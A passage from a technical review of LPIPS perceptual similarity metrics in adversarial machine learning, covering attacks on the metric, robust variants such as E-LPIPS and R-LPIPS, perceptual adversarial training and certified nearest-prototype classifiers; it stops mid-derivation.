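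Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed in *E-LPIPS* that an attacker can make the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a nearly unchanged copy larger than the typical distance between different photographs. They searched for the small L2 change to a photograph that increased standard LPIPS most. With VGG, the resulting distance averaged 3.1 times the mean distance between different photographs in their dataset. With SqueezeNet, a small classifier, it was 1.7 times.

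### Is 0.5 the point where changes become visible?

The search in *R-LPIPS* altered photographs to maximise the mean squared difference between the network's activations on the original and altered images. It changed no colour value by more than 0.05, yet nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation photographs ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals. *R-LPIPS* counts this as a failure of LPIPS, on the grounds that changes of 0.05 are nearly imperceptible while distances above 0.5 are visible to people. It cites Laidlaw and colleagues for the second claim.

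The human study doesn't support treating that bound as a cut-off for what people notice. Participants noticed some of LPA's changes at half the bound, and at twice the bound they called fewer than half of LPA's image pairs different.

The two papers also use different scales. The 0.5 in the human study is an unsquared distance, while *R-LPIPS* uses the standard version, which is squared. If every weight were 1, a squared distance of 0.5 would equal an unsquared distance of about 0.71.

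The same study casts doubt on the claim that the pixel changes are nearly imperceptible. A limit of 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, and participants called 39% of L∞ pairs different at a limit of 8 steps. Those L∞ attacks targeted a classifier, so changes aimed at LPIPS might be easier or harder to see. Still, some of the large distances in the *R-LPIPS* experiment may come from changes that people would notice.

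We can still compare pixel changes that target a classifier with those that target the metric itself. In the RAID collection, attacks on classifiers had a mean standard LPIPS distance of 0.24 at an L∞ limit of 16 steps. The *R-LPIPS* search, which targeted the metric, exceeded 0.5 at a limit of 13. If both used the same backbone, targeting the metric at least doubled the distance, even with a smaller pixel limit.

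### Errors that carry over from one metric to another

An attacker may not know which metric a defender will use, so Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS and tested the same images on other metrics. Their attack, StAdv, shifts parts of a picture slightly. It reversed 4,658 correct rankings, and they kept the 2,726 images whose changes were smallest and impossible to see on inspection.

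These images reversed 6% of the rankings that LPIPS with VGG had gotten right, and 31% for one version of PIM, a metric designed to tolerate small shifts. After 20 more PGD steps against AlexNet, they reversed 43% for LPIPS with VGG, 33% for DISTS and 12% for L2. Different learned metrics therefore share some errors.

Transfer was much weaker on a second dataset, PieAPP, which has 256-pixel images. PGD images made against AlexNet reversed 11.4% of the rankings that LPIPS with VGG had gotten right, and a smaller share for every other metric tested. Ghildyal and Liu had selected items on which people strongly preferred one copy, which probably made these rankings harder to reverse.

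A metric that resists borrowed attacks can still be vulnerable to direct ones. ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS modified to tolerate small shifts, lost only 13% of its correct rankings to the combined attack with AlexNet. When Ghildyal and Liu ran PGD directly against ST-LPIPS on 64-pixel PieAPP images, it lost 82%.

### Small distances between images that look different

Optimising an attack under a distance bound tends to exploit the metric's errors, even when the attack isn't designed to. Suppose two changes to an image fool a classifier equally well. One is barely visible but has an LPIPS distance of 0.35, and the other is obvious but has a distance of 0.25. With a bound of 0.3, an attack can use only the obvious one. Over thousands of possible changes, this selection tends to favour images whose distance is too small for how different they look from the original. The blur and JPEG compression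 in BAPPS were not selected this way.

LPA searches for images that fool a classifier, and some of these happen to look different from the original. Kettunen and colleagues searched for different-looking images directly. They took a source photograph $a$ and an unrelated target photograph $b$, then looked for an image $x$ that was as close as possible to the target in pixels while staying close to the source in LPIPS:

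$$\min_x \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a, x) \le \varepsilon$$

They set ε to the distance between the source and a slightly noisy copy of it. The search found images within that distance that looked very different from the source. If LPIPS matched human vision, they would have looked about as close to the source as the noisy copy does. Over 30 photographs, the images it found were about 16 times as far from the source in L2 as the noisy copy when LPIPS used VGG, and 15 times as far when it used SqueezeNet. L2 is a poor guide to visibility, so these ratios alone don't prove much, and the example images are more persuasive evidence.

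The bound in this experiment varied by photograph, so the result doesn't measure which images fit inside a bound of 0.3. But wherever the noisy copy was less than a standard 0.3 from its source, the image the search found was also inside a 0.3 bound for that network. Kettunen and colleagues did not attack AlexNet, which is LPA's usual backbone.

In another experiment, they took ten slightly shifted copies of one picture and searched for the image with the smallest sum of squared distances to all ten. There was no target photograph to pull the image away, and a sensible answer would look like the copies. Under LPIPS, the search settled on an image that looked even less like the copies than their blurry pixel average did.

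### How large are the blind spots?

For a small pixel change $v$ to a photograph $x_0$, standard LPIPS is approximately

$$d(x_0, x_0 + v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue gives the sensitivity in the direction that LPIPS responds to most, and its smallest gives the sensitivity in the direction that it responds to least. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that the largest was 112 million times the smallest, on average, for 64-pixel images.

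Because the distance grows with the square of the change, we take the square root of that ratio to compare lengths. A change in the least sensitive direction could be about 10,600 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction and have the same LPIPS distance. The factor was 100 in the earlier example with two grey pixels, and the same limits on large changes apply here. The ratio still explains how one metric can produce enormous overestimates and underestimates.

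Ghildyal and Liu also found underestimates by running their PGD attack in reverse. They took the copy that people had unanimously called less similar to the original and added a faint change to make LPIPS rank it as closer. This worked on 59.9% of the items that LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked correctly, even though the copy still had all its original damage. An attacker could likewise make a visible edit to an image and then add faint noise to lower its distance from the original.

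### Maximum differentiation and metamers

Vision researchers look for such errors more systematically with the maximum differentiation test, which Wang and Simoncelli introduced in 2008. The researcher holds one metric constant and generates images that make another metric as high and as low as possible. Viewers then compare the images. If one looks much more different from the original than the other does, the metric held constant doesn't capture a difference that people can see. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this search is related to their attacks.

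The two main attacks by Kettunen and colleagues have nearly the same form as a maximum differentiation test. One limits LPIPS while making the L2 distance from the original image large, and the other limits L2 while increasing LPIPS. For a full test, researchers would also have to show the resulting images to viewers and record their judgements.

Images that are close in LPIPS but look different are closely related to metamers. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. A model metamer is an image constructed to produce nearly the same activations in a neural network as another image, regardless of how it looks to people. When the two images come from different photographs or classes, researchers often call the match a feature collision.

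A match at one layer doesn't guarantee a small LPIPS distance, because LPIPS compares several layers. Two images could match in the last layer of AlexNet and still be far apart in the first, which keeps much of the detail that later layers discard. Kettunen and colleagues attacked the complete distance, so their experiment is more informative about LPIPS than a collision at a single layer would be. Neither they nor Ghildyal and Liu set a fixed LPIPS bound near 0.3, so their results don't show how different an image can look within such a bound.

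### Can LPIPS compare different kinds of attack?

Researchers often want to know which of two attacks is harder to see when the attacks use different bounds. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could be used to make this comparison for L∞ and Wasserstein attacks. A Wasserstein bound limits how much colour intensity the attacker can move between pixels and how far.

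He attacked VGG-16 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each photograph, he also made ten "fake adversaries" by adding changes that the attack had designed for other photographs. At an L∞ bound of 0.05, the real attack fooled VGG-16 on 99% of images, and the fakes fooled it on 7.2%. The real and fake changes were the same size and looked similar, so a good perceptual metric should give both groups similar distances.

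The table shows how far apart the two groups' standard LPIPS scores were, measured as the average shift needed to turn one set of scores into the other.

| Attack on VGG-16 | LPIPS with VGG-16 | LPIPS with AlexNet | LPIPS with SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, bound of 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Wasserstein, Frank-Wolfe method | not reported | 0.157 | 0.181 |
| Wasserstein, IIW method | not reported | 0.513 | 0.259 |

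The first row supports measuring distance with a separate network. When LPIPS used VGG-16, the same architecture as the classifier, the real adversarial examples had larger distances than the fakes. With AlexNet or SqueezeNet, this difference almost disappeared. For Wasserstein attacks, the difference remained large, and with AlexNet and the IIW method it was more than 0.3, which is itself a standard bound. Bezirganyan concluded that researchers can't use LPIPS to compare Wasserstein attacks with other kinds, and that they still need to survey people.

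His comparison depends on the fakes looking as altered as the real examples. That is plausible for L∞ noise, which looks much the same on any photograph. A Wasserstein change moves colour between nearby pixels, so it depends more on the underlying picture and may look different on another photograph. Bezirganyan acknowledges that the fakes might not be equally imperceptible. He also kept only the fakes that VGG-16 labelled correctly, which could have removed the more heavily altered ones. Part of the difference in LPIPS may therefore reflect a real difference in appearance.

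LPIPS seems to have sorted some of these images well. At the larger IIW bound, the adversarial examples fell into two clusters. Bezirganyan looked at samples from both and found that those with distances below 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from their originals, while those above 0.2 had very noticeable changes. This was one person's inspection of one attack, but it suggests that a standard bound of 0.3 would allow some obvious Wasserstein changes.

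Laidlaw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about using LPIPS to compare attacks. They measured L∞, L2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks on ImageNet-100 and found that attacks people noticed about equally often had similar LPIPS distances but vastly different pixel-norm distances. A classifier would need a huge L2 or L∞ training bound to cover all five attacks, whereas a moderate LPIPS bound can cover most of them.

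The two findings are compatible because the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues covered five familiar kinds of attack but no Wasserstein attacks, and Bezirganyan tested two of those without collecting human answers. "About equally often" was also a loose description, since recolouring was much easier to see than the other attacks at the medium bounds. The evidence supports LPIPS as a rough common scale for the attacks in the human study. For a new kind of attack, someone has to show the images to people before relying on the scale.

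### Averaging over random views

Kettunen and colleagues tried to remove the blind spots by averaging the distance over many random transformations of the images. Their metric, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour swap, brightness change and reduction in size to both images before each comparison. A change that barely affects the distance under one transformation may affect it more under another. The metric also compares more layers, including the raw pixels, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations.

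Under the attack that pulled images towards an unrelated photograph, these additions cut the L2 distance from about 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times. Extra layers and smoother pooling came first and brought the ratio to 14.5. Shifts, rotations and swaps then lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, several image sizes to 4.6, and the random switching to 3.0. The attacker knew about the transformations and optimised against their average, so the improvement didn't come just from keeping them secret. On BAPPS, E-LPIPS scored 69.2%, between the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS.

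Overestimates also became smaller but didn't disappear. The attack that used a small L2 change could still raise E-LPIPS to 0.63 times the mean distance between different photographs. On the StAdv images that Ghildyal and Liu had made against AlexNet, E-LPIPS lost 21% of its correct rankings, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG. E-LPIPS did better on PieAPP with PGD, where it lost 1.4%, compared with 11.4% for LPIPS with VGG.

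E-LPIPS would also be awkward to use as a bound because each measurement is random, so an image near the limit may pass once and fail the next time. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 measurements when precision matters.

### Training the metric to resist attack

R-LPIPS instead changes the learned weights and leaves AlexNet the same. An attacker alters one of the two damaged copies in each BAPPS item, and training adjusts the weights until the metric matches people's judgments despite the alteration.

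The improvement on BAPPS was uneven. When an attacker altered one copy by up to 8/255, R-LPIPS scored 75.2% on damage from small neural networks, compared with 70.0% for LPIPS. It scored 66.3% against 64.2% on conventional damage such as blur, but slightly lower on colouring software, 58.0% against 58.7%. When the attacker could alter both copies, R-LPIPS had almost no advantage on conventional damage (63.9% against 63.5%). Without an attack, it lost 3.6 points on conventional damage.

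*R-LPIPS* presents another result as stronger evidence. The search that had pushed ordinary LPIPS distances above 0.5 produced distances far below 0.5 when it targeted R-LPIPS. But changing the weights also changes the metric's scale. Dividing every weight by ten would divide every squared distance by a hundred without changing how the metric ranks images. Low distances therefore don't show that R-LPIPS is robust unless someone also measures the R-LPIPS distance at which people begin to see a difference.

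The same problem affects the paper's attack on classifiers trained with PAT. R-PPGD and R-LPA are versions of PPGD and LPA that use R-LPIPS as the distance. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a nominal bound of 0.5 for every attack.

| Classifier | PPGD | LPA | R-PPGD | R-LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-bounded PAT | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

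*R-LPIPS* takes the drop as proof that the new attacks are stronger. They may be, but if R-LPIPS gives smaller numbers than LPIPS for the same change, a bound of 0.5 on R-LPIPS allows larger changes than the same bound on LPIPS. The paper shows examples and calls the changes invisible, but it reports no human study. A fair test would set the R-LPIPS bound so that people notice R-LPA's changes as often as LPA's, and then compare the accuracies.

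A more ambitious fix is to replace the backbone. In 2025, Croce and colleagues built perceptual metrics on versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, after adversarial training had made it less sensitive to small pixel changes. This addresses overestimates, because a faint change can no longer move the activations far, but it doesn't rule out underestimates. A network that gave the same output for every image would be perfectly stable, yet the distance between any two images would be zero. Evidence of stability therefore has to be paired with evidence that the metric still responds to differences people see. The new backbone would also need its own visibility study.

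### Using several metrics

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, write that no imperceptibility metric is universally perfect, and they report nine. Six, including LPIPS and DISTS, compare the altered image with the original. Two score the altered image alone, and one compares whole sets of images.

Their method modifies existing L∞ attacks by penalising the largest change to any colour value. For one standard attack at a bound of 16 steps, it lowered LPIPS by 31% and NIQE by 21%. NIQE measures how unnatural an image looks by itself. The search used neither metric, so it was not directly optimised to exploit the blind spots of either. The improvement is therefore more believable than a fall in LPIPS from an attack that minimises LPIPS.

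They also compare attacks at equal success rates by running each one at bounds from 2 to 32 steps. This avoids a common confusion, where an attack looks less visible only because it succeeds less often. Human viewers are still needed, because the visibility scores come from metrics.

A bound can also combine several metrics and include an image only if it is close to the original under all of them. This reduces underestimates, because an attacker must find a visible change that every metric underestimates. An L2 limit, for example, would exclude the heavily altered images that Kettunen and colleagues produced. But combining metrics makes overestimates more common, since a single metric that overestimates the distance is enough to exclude an invisible change. The same L2 limit could exclude a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, a kind of change that perceptual bounds were meant to include.

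## Does training within a perceptual bound protect against other attacks?

Training within a perceptual bound protects against other attacks to some extent. The best ImageNet-100 classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained within an LPIPS bound withstood five other kinds of attack on about a third of the photographs, compared with an eighth for the best classifier trained within a pixel bound. The LPIPS-trained classifier still failed on nearly every photograph when LPA searched within an unsquared AlexNet distance of 0.5.

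### How PAT works

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, θ, to lower its average loss on the training images. Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) lowers the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the bound:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) \Big]$$

The attacker chooses the altered image $\tilde{x}$ to raise the loss, and training then changes the weights to lower it. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Suppose a classifier gives "robin" a probability of 90% for a photograph of a robin, but 10% for the worst altered image within the bound. The loss is 0.11 for the photograph and 2.3 for the altered image. Ordinary training can lower the photograph's loss by at most 0.11, while PAT changes the weights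 to reduce the loss of 2.3 on the altered image.

Nobody can find the exact worst image, so PAT instead uses the image that Fast-LPA finds in ten steps. Training against L∞ attacks uses the same formula with a different distance.

Training within a moderate LPIPS bound could protect against other attacks if that one bound includes recoloured, warped and faintly noisy images. To show that it does, Laidlaw and colleagues compared which photographs were vulnerable to each attack. Nearly all those vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were also vulnerable to LPA, while the L2 and spatial groups overlapped only partly. The overlap with LPA is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that succeeds on almost every photograph will also succeed on most of those vulnerable to any other attack. A photograph can also be vulnerable to both LPA and a spatial attack even if the spatially altered version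 lies outside the LPIPS bound.

### The 2021 results

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 at the medium bounds from the human study. "All five" is the share of photographs that a model classifies correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
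| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Random choice of the five | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT did better overall mainly because it wasn't very weak against any of the attacks. L2 training did about as well against pixel and JPEG attacks but much worse against StAdv, which shifts parts of the picture. A classifier trained on one kind of attack usually beat PAT against that attack. JPEG training, for example, kept 74.8% accuracy under JPEG attacks, but only 0.1% under all five attacks.

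PAT with AlexNet was also slightly more accurate than L2 training on unaltered photographs, so its advantage did not come from giving up more of that accuracy. Both were well below the 89.1% accuracy of a normally trained classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the best PAT classifier kept 27.8% accuracy under four attacks (the same set without JPEG), but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 94.8% after normal training. Self-bounded PAT kept 21.9% under the four attacks and 82.4% on unaltered images. Training on whichever of the four attacks raised the loss most gave almost the same results, 21.4% and 84.0%. Self-bounded PAT did not train on any of the four and took a quarter of the training time.

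On CIFAR-10, PAT reached 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a model trained specifically against that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better because it used larger changes in training, so they doubled the bound for the StAdv-trained model, and its accuracy rose to 76.1%. At least some of PAT's success therefore comes from the size of the changes used in training.

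LPA remained effective against all these classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier with 27.8% accuracy had been trained at a nominal AlexNet bound of 1, yet LPA at a bound of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 9.8%, and versions of LPA that use R-LPIPS reduced it further. The other attacks each search only some kinds of change, while LPA can combine them. A classifier can learn to resist the weaker attacks and still have adversarial examples throughout the bound.

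### What the training bound leaves out

Two classifiers with the same nominal training bound can differ greatly in robustness. The table shows this for CIFAR-10. "All four" again means the four attacks that PAT did not use.

| Network that measures distance | Training bound | Projection | Unaltered | L∞ | StAdv | All four | LPA at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.4 | No | 84.1% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
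| The classifier | 0.5 | Yes | 83.9% | 35.7% | 17.9% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| The classifier | 0.5 | No | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | No | 80.0% | 35.5% | 33.2% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| AlexNet | 1 | No | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Fast-LPA skips a projection step. When Laidlaw and colleagues included that step in training at a bound of 0.5, accuracy under all four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 0.4 without projection had a similar effect, which supports their explanation that skipping projection makes the real bound larger. But the match is rough, because the two classifiers' accuracy under StAdv differs by nearly eight points.

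Most of the differences in the "all four" column come from StAdv. Accuracy under L∞ attacks changes much less, and it falls when the AlexNet bound rises from 0.7 to 1, so a larger perceptual bound doesn't improve protection against every attack. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report training at 0.3, but the drop in accuracy between the bounds of 0.5 and 0.4 suggests that a self-bounded classifier trained at 0.3 would have little protection against StAdv at this strength.

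The network used to measure distance also matters. AlexNet gives larger distances than a PAT-trained classifier, but less than twice as large. The average test attack was therefore 13% beyond an AlexNet bound of 1 and 76% beyond a self-bounded limit of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues tried an AlexNet bound of 0.7 to make the two more comparable. They reported that the average attack was about 80% beyond that bound, but their average distance of 1.13 is 61% beyond it.

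In all three cases, the average attack was outside the nominal training bound, so PAT's protection can't come only from having covered these attacks in training. Some of it may come from Fast-LPA overshooting the bound, and some from the classifier generalising to larger changes.

The details of Fast-LPA also matter. Keeping its penalty weight λ constant, instead of raising it, lowered self-bounded PAT's accuracy under all four attacks from 21.9% to 8.1%. Keeping the step size constant, instead of shrinking it, lowered that accuracy to 17.2%. Doing both lowered it to 19.6%, even though the average accuracy across the four attacks rose from 45.6% to 49.2%.

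PAT normally attacks only the training images that the classifier already gets right. Attacking every image raised accuracy under all four attacks to 26.8%, close to the best AlexNet result, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 74.5%.

### Is LPIPS responsible for the protection?

PAT combines a perceptual distance with a penalty, so either could explain its results. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the penalty but replaced LPIPS with ordinary L2 distance. For a pixel change δ, their training attack solves

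$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) - \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

This formula penalizes distance with a multiplier λ but sets no bound on it. The change grows until another unit of distance would add less than λ to the loss. λ follows the same five-step schedule for every image. Images that the classifier labels confidently and correctly tend to get large changes, while those it already gets badly wrong get almost none.

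The comparison with PAT used versions of both methods tuned to nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this method averaged 55.4% accuracy on seven kinds of change that neither method had used in training, while PAT averaged 49.4%. On ImageNet-100, the averages were 40.5% for this method and 37.4% for PAT.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were concentrated in random noise and JPEG attacks, at about 13 or 14 points each. PAT was still almost four points better against StAdv. Two of the seven changes, random noise and blur, don't involve an attacker, and without them the method's lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.2. Training with a pixel distance can therefore protect against a broad range of attacks, but LPIPS may still help against spatial changes.

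Azizmalayeri and Rohban also offer a mathematical explanation. Let $W(\varepsilon)$ be the worst loss within an L2 distance of ε. Where their attack stops, the slope of $W$ equals λ, so for a slightly larger distance

$$W(\varepsilon + \Delta) \approx W(\varepsilon) + \lambda \Delta$$

If λ is small, an unseen attack that goes a little further than the training attack can raise the loss only a little. The argument doesn't cover changes with a much larger L2 distance, such as shifting a sharp picture sideways. The measured slopes only partly fit the argument. The paper's method had the smallest average slope, 0.38, but L∞ training had a smaller slope than PAT (0.63 against 0.76) and still did 8.6 points worse than PAT on the unseen changes.

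Azizmalayeri and Rohban did test LPA. At a bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their classifier's accuracy under attack was 1.5% and the PAT classifier's was 5.1%. At 0.25 on ImageNet-100, the figures were 8.9% and 6.4%. If they measured distance as Laidlaw and colleagues did, the robust accuracy of the two ImageNet-100 classifiers can't be any higher at an unsquared distance of 0.3.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban's results also count against using LPA as a proxy for other attacks. Of the 14 training methods they compared on CIFAR-10, an L2 method called DDN had the highest accuracy under LPA (17.9%) but the lowest average accuracy on unseen changes (36.1%). Laidlaw and colleagues recommend LPA as a proxy because their most LPA-resistant classifiers also did best against other attacks.

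### Later comparisons

In MultiRobustBench, which includes LPA at bounds up to 0.5, PAT ranked second of 16 classifiers by worst result and sixth by average. Against the attack it handled worst, PAT had 3.04% of the accuracy of a classifier trained for that attack, so it classified at most 3.04% of the images correctly. Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would get 10% right. The top classifier by worst result, PAT with an added penalty from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, scored 3.30% on the same measure. Dai and colleagues found that all 16 classifiers did worse than guessing in their worst case.

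The average scores look much better. A classifier trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, with extra training images, had the highest average, 67.8. The second highest, 65.4, belonged to a classifier trained only against L2 changes but with a million synthetic images. When Dai and colleagues gave a PAT classifier the same kind of extra data, its average rose to 69.1 but its worst-case score barely changed. They measured that average with weaker pixel attacks than those on the leaderboard.

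Warping attacks were the hardest to withstand. PAT scored higher than any other classifier against StAdv, a warping attack, but its score was only 50.4 out of 100. Longer training raised PAT's average score but lowered its worst-case score, and Dai and colleagues traced the decline to elastic attacks, another kind of warping. Training on one perceptual distance can therefore make a classifier less robust to some changes while making it more robust to most.

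Papers on newer defences often test them against a different set of "unseen" attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for 12 attacks, including StAdv, recolouring, snow and a kaleidoscope effect, but not LPA. A classifier trained only on L∞ attacks averaged 61.7% accuracy across the 12 and withstood all of them on 13.2% of images. Adding a regularisation term raised these figures to 62.1% and 16.0% at one setting, but doubling its strength lowered the second figure to 13.8%.

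*DBLP* (2025) describes a purification defence, which cleans up an image before classifying it. Its CIFAR-10 tests use L∞ attacks for training and treat L1 and L2 attacks as unseen, and it reports a 7.23% improvement over earlier methods. The tests cover only pixel changes under these three norms, so they provide no evidence about LPA, warping or recolouring.

### Visible changes that keep the class

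A classifier should also handle visible changes that don't alter an object's class, such as fog, strong blur or a sticker over part of the object. PAT helps with some of these. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the extra errors that 15 kinds of random damage caused on ImageNet-100, relative to AlexNet's extra errors. On this measure, where lower is better, self-bounded PAT scored 0.37, L2 training 0.41 and normal training 0.55. But PAT did slightly worse than normal training on weather effects, scoring 0.60 against 0.56. The measure covers only extra errors, so it doesn't reflect PAT's lower accuracy on undamaged photographs.

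Whether a bound of 0.3 includes sticker (patch) attacks can depend on the version of LPIPS. *IAP* (2025), which proposes a less visible adversarial patch, measured three older patch attacks that succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. Their LPIPS distances were 0.19, 0.22 and 0.27 over the whole image, and 0.69 to 0.86 within the patch. If these are standard distances, all three attacks fit within a standard bound of 0.3. With all weights equal to 1, the unsquared whole-image distances would be about 0.44 to 0.52, so an unsquared bound of 0.3 would exclude them.

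Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, presented at CVPR 2025, propose measuring whether a change moves an image towards another class, however visible the change is. They call their measure Projected Displacement (PD). For a photograph $x$ and a photograph $x'$ from another class, the direction from one to the other is "unsafe", because going all the way changes the true class. The threat of a change δ is

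$$d_{PD}(x, \delta) = \max_{x'}\ \frac{\max(0,\ \langle \delta, u \rangle)}{\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x' - x \rVert_2}, \qquad u = \frac{x' - x}{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}$$

The product $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the length of the part of the change that points towards $x'$. Moving halfway to $x'$ gives a threat of at least 1. With 50 example photographs for each of ImageNet's 999 other classes, the formula checks 49,950 directions.

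Suppose an image has two black pixels, and the only example from another class has a white first pixel and a black second one. Raising the first pixel by 0.3 and the second by 0.9 is a change with an L2 length of 0.95 and a threat of 0.6. Raising only the first pixel, by 0.6, has a smaller L2 length of 0.6 but a higher threat of 1.2.

Random noise usually has a low threat because it rarely points towards any particular photograph. In a 224-pixel image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an L2 length of about 39 (ignoring clipping), but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 along any given direction.

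Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 kinds and strengths of damage, including noise, blur, compression and occlusion, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They also measured the differences between photographs of different classes. No L∞ limit separated the damage from the class differences well, because much of the harmless damage was as large as a class difference. A limit on either PD or DreamSim, a newer perceptual metric fitted to human judgements, could exclude the class differences while including most of the damage. Some severe blur and noise scored low on PD but high on DreamSim. The study did not test LPIPS.

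These comparisons use averages for each kind of damage, and individual photographs can differ. In one example, motion blur on a photograph of a rose hip had a threat of 1.30, above the study's cut-off of 1, although the fruit was still recognisable.

If we knew exactly where the true class changes, a threat below 1 would guarantee that the class stays the same. The practical formula uses example photographs and the factor of ½ instead, so it doesn't provide that guarantee. An edit could reach another class in a direction that none of the examples cover.

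Muthukumar and colleagues also offer a version of PD that counts only the pixels inside an outline of the main object. In their example, damage to the background had a threat of 1.4 under ordinary PD and 0 under this version. A sticker placed entirely in the background would also score 0, so a limit on this version would allow a sticker of any size that fits there.

The study then attacked existing classifiers with L∞ changes of up to 16/255 and adjusted the altered images to fit within a PD limit as well. Adding the PD limit raised the strongest classifier's accuracy from 25% to 32% and another's from 4% to 17%. Some rise is expected, since the added limit leaves the attacker fewer options. The attack also searched for mistakes before applying the PD limit, so a search designed for PD might find more. As described, the test also uses 16/255 (about 0.06) as the PD limit, far below the cut-off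 of 1. The study did not train any classifiers within a PD limit.

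## Can robustness within a perceptual bound be proved?

Researchers can prove robustness within a perceptual bound for one simple kind of classifier, the nearest prototype classifier. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built one for CIFAR-10 that provably classifies 40.5% of test images correctly under any change within an LPIPS bound. The bound was probably an unsquared AlexNet distance of 0.5, in which case the guarantee also covers a bound of 0.3.

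A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance $r$ of a given image, including images that an attack such as LPA never tries. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for distance $r$. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

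A certificate proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same within the certified bound, not that the answer is correct. If a classifier mislabels a robin as a truck, the image may still have a large certificate for "truck".

### The simplest certificate

A nearest prototype classifier stores one or more reference points, called prototypes, for each class and assigns an image the class of the nearest one. Voráček and Hein place the prototypes in the space of AlexNet activations, where unsquared LPIPS is the straight-line distance. Training sets the prototypes' positions, which don't have to match the activations of any real image.

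Suppose an image $x$ is at distance $d_{\text{right}}$ from the nearest prototype of its own class and $d_{\text{wrong}}$ from the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker changes it to $\tilde{x}$, at most $r$ away. By the triangle inequality, the change can add at most $r$ to the first distance and take at most $r$ off the second:

$$d(\tilde{x}, w_{\text{right}}) \le d_{\text{right}} + r, \qquad d(\tilde{x}, w_{\text{wrong}}) \ge d_{\text{wrong}} - r$$

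The right prototype is still nearer if $d_{\text{right}} + r < d_{\text{wrong}} - r$, which means that

$$r < \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

If an input is 0.8 from the right prototype and 1.5 from the nearest wrong one, the answer can't change within a distance of 0.35. At a bound of 0.3, an attacker could at worst raise the first distance to 1.1 and lower the second to 1.2, so the right prototype would still be closer. The proof also covers the other wrong prototypes, because they start further away.

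### A tighter certificate from the same distances

The half-gap proof assumes that one change can move the image straight away from the right prototype and straight towards the wrong one. This is possible only if the image lies on the line between them. Otherwise the two directions differ, and the attacker has to compromise between them.

The points equally far from two prototypes form a flat plane halfway between them, and the answer changes when the image crosses it. To find the distance to the plane, write $z$ for the image's activations and $u$ for the attacker's change to them. The right prototype stays nearer as long as

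$$\lVert z + u - w_{\text{right}} \rVert_2^2 < \lVert z + u - w_{\text{wrong}} \rVert_2^2$$

Expanding both sides produces the term $\lVert u \rVert_2^2$ twice, and it cancels. What remains is

$$2\, u^\top (w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{right}}) < d_{\text{wrong}}^2 - d_{\text{right}}^2$$

The left side is largest when $u$ points from the right prototype towards the wrong one. It then equals twice the length of $u$ times the distance between the prototypes. The answer therefore can't change if

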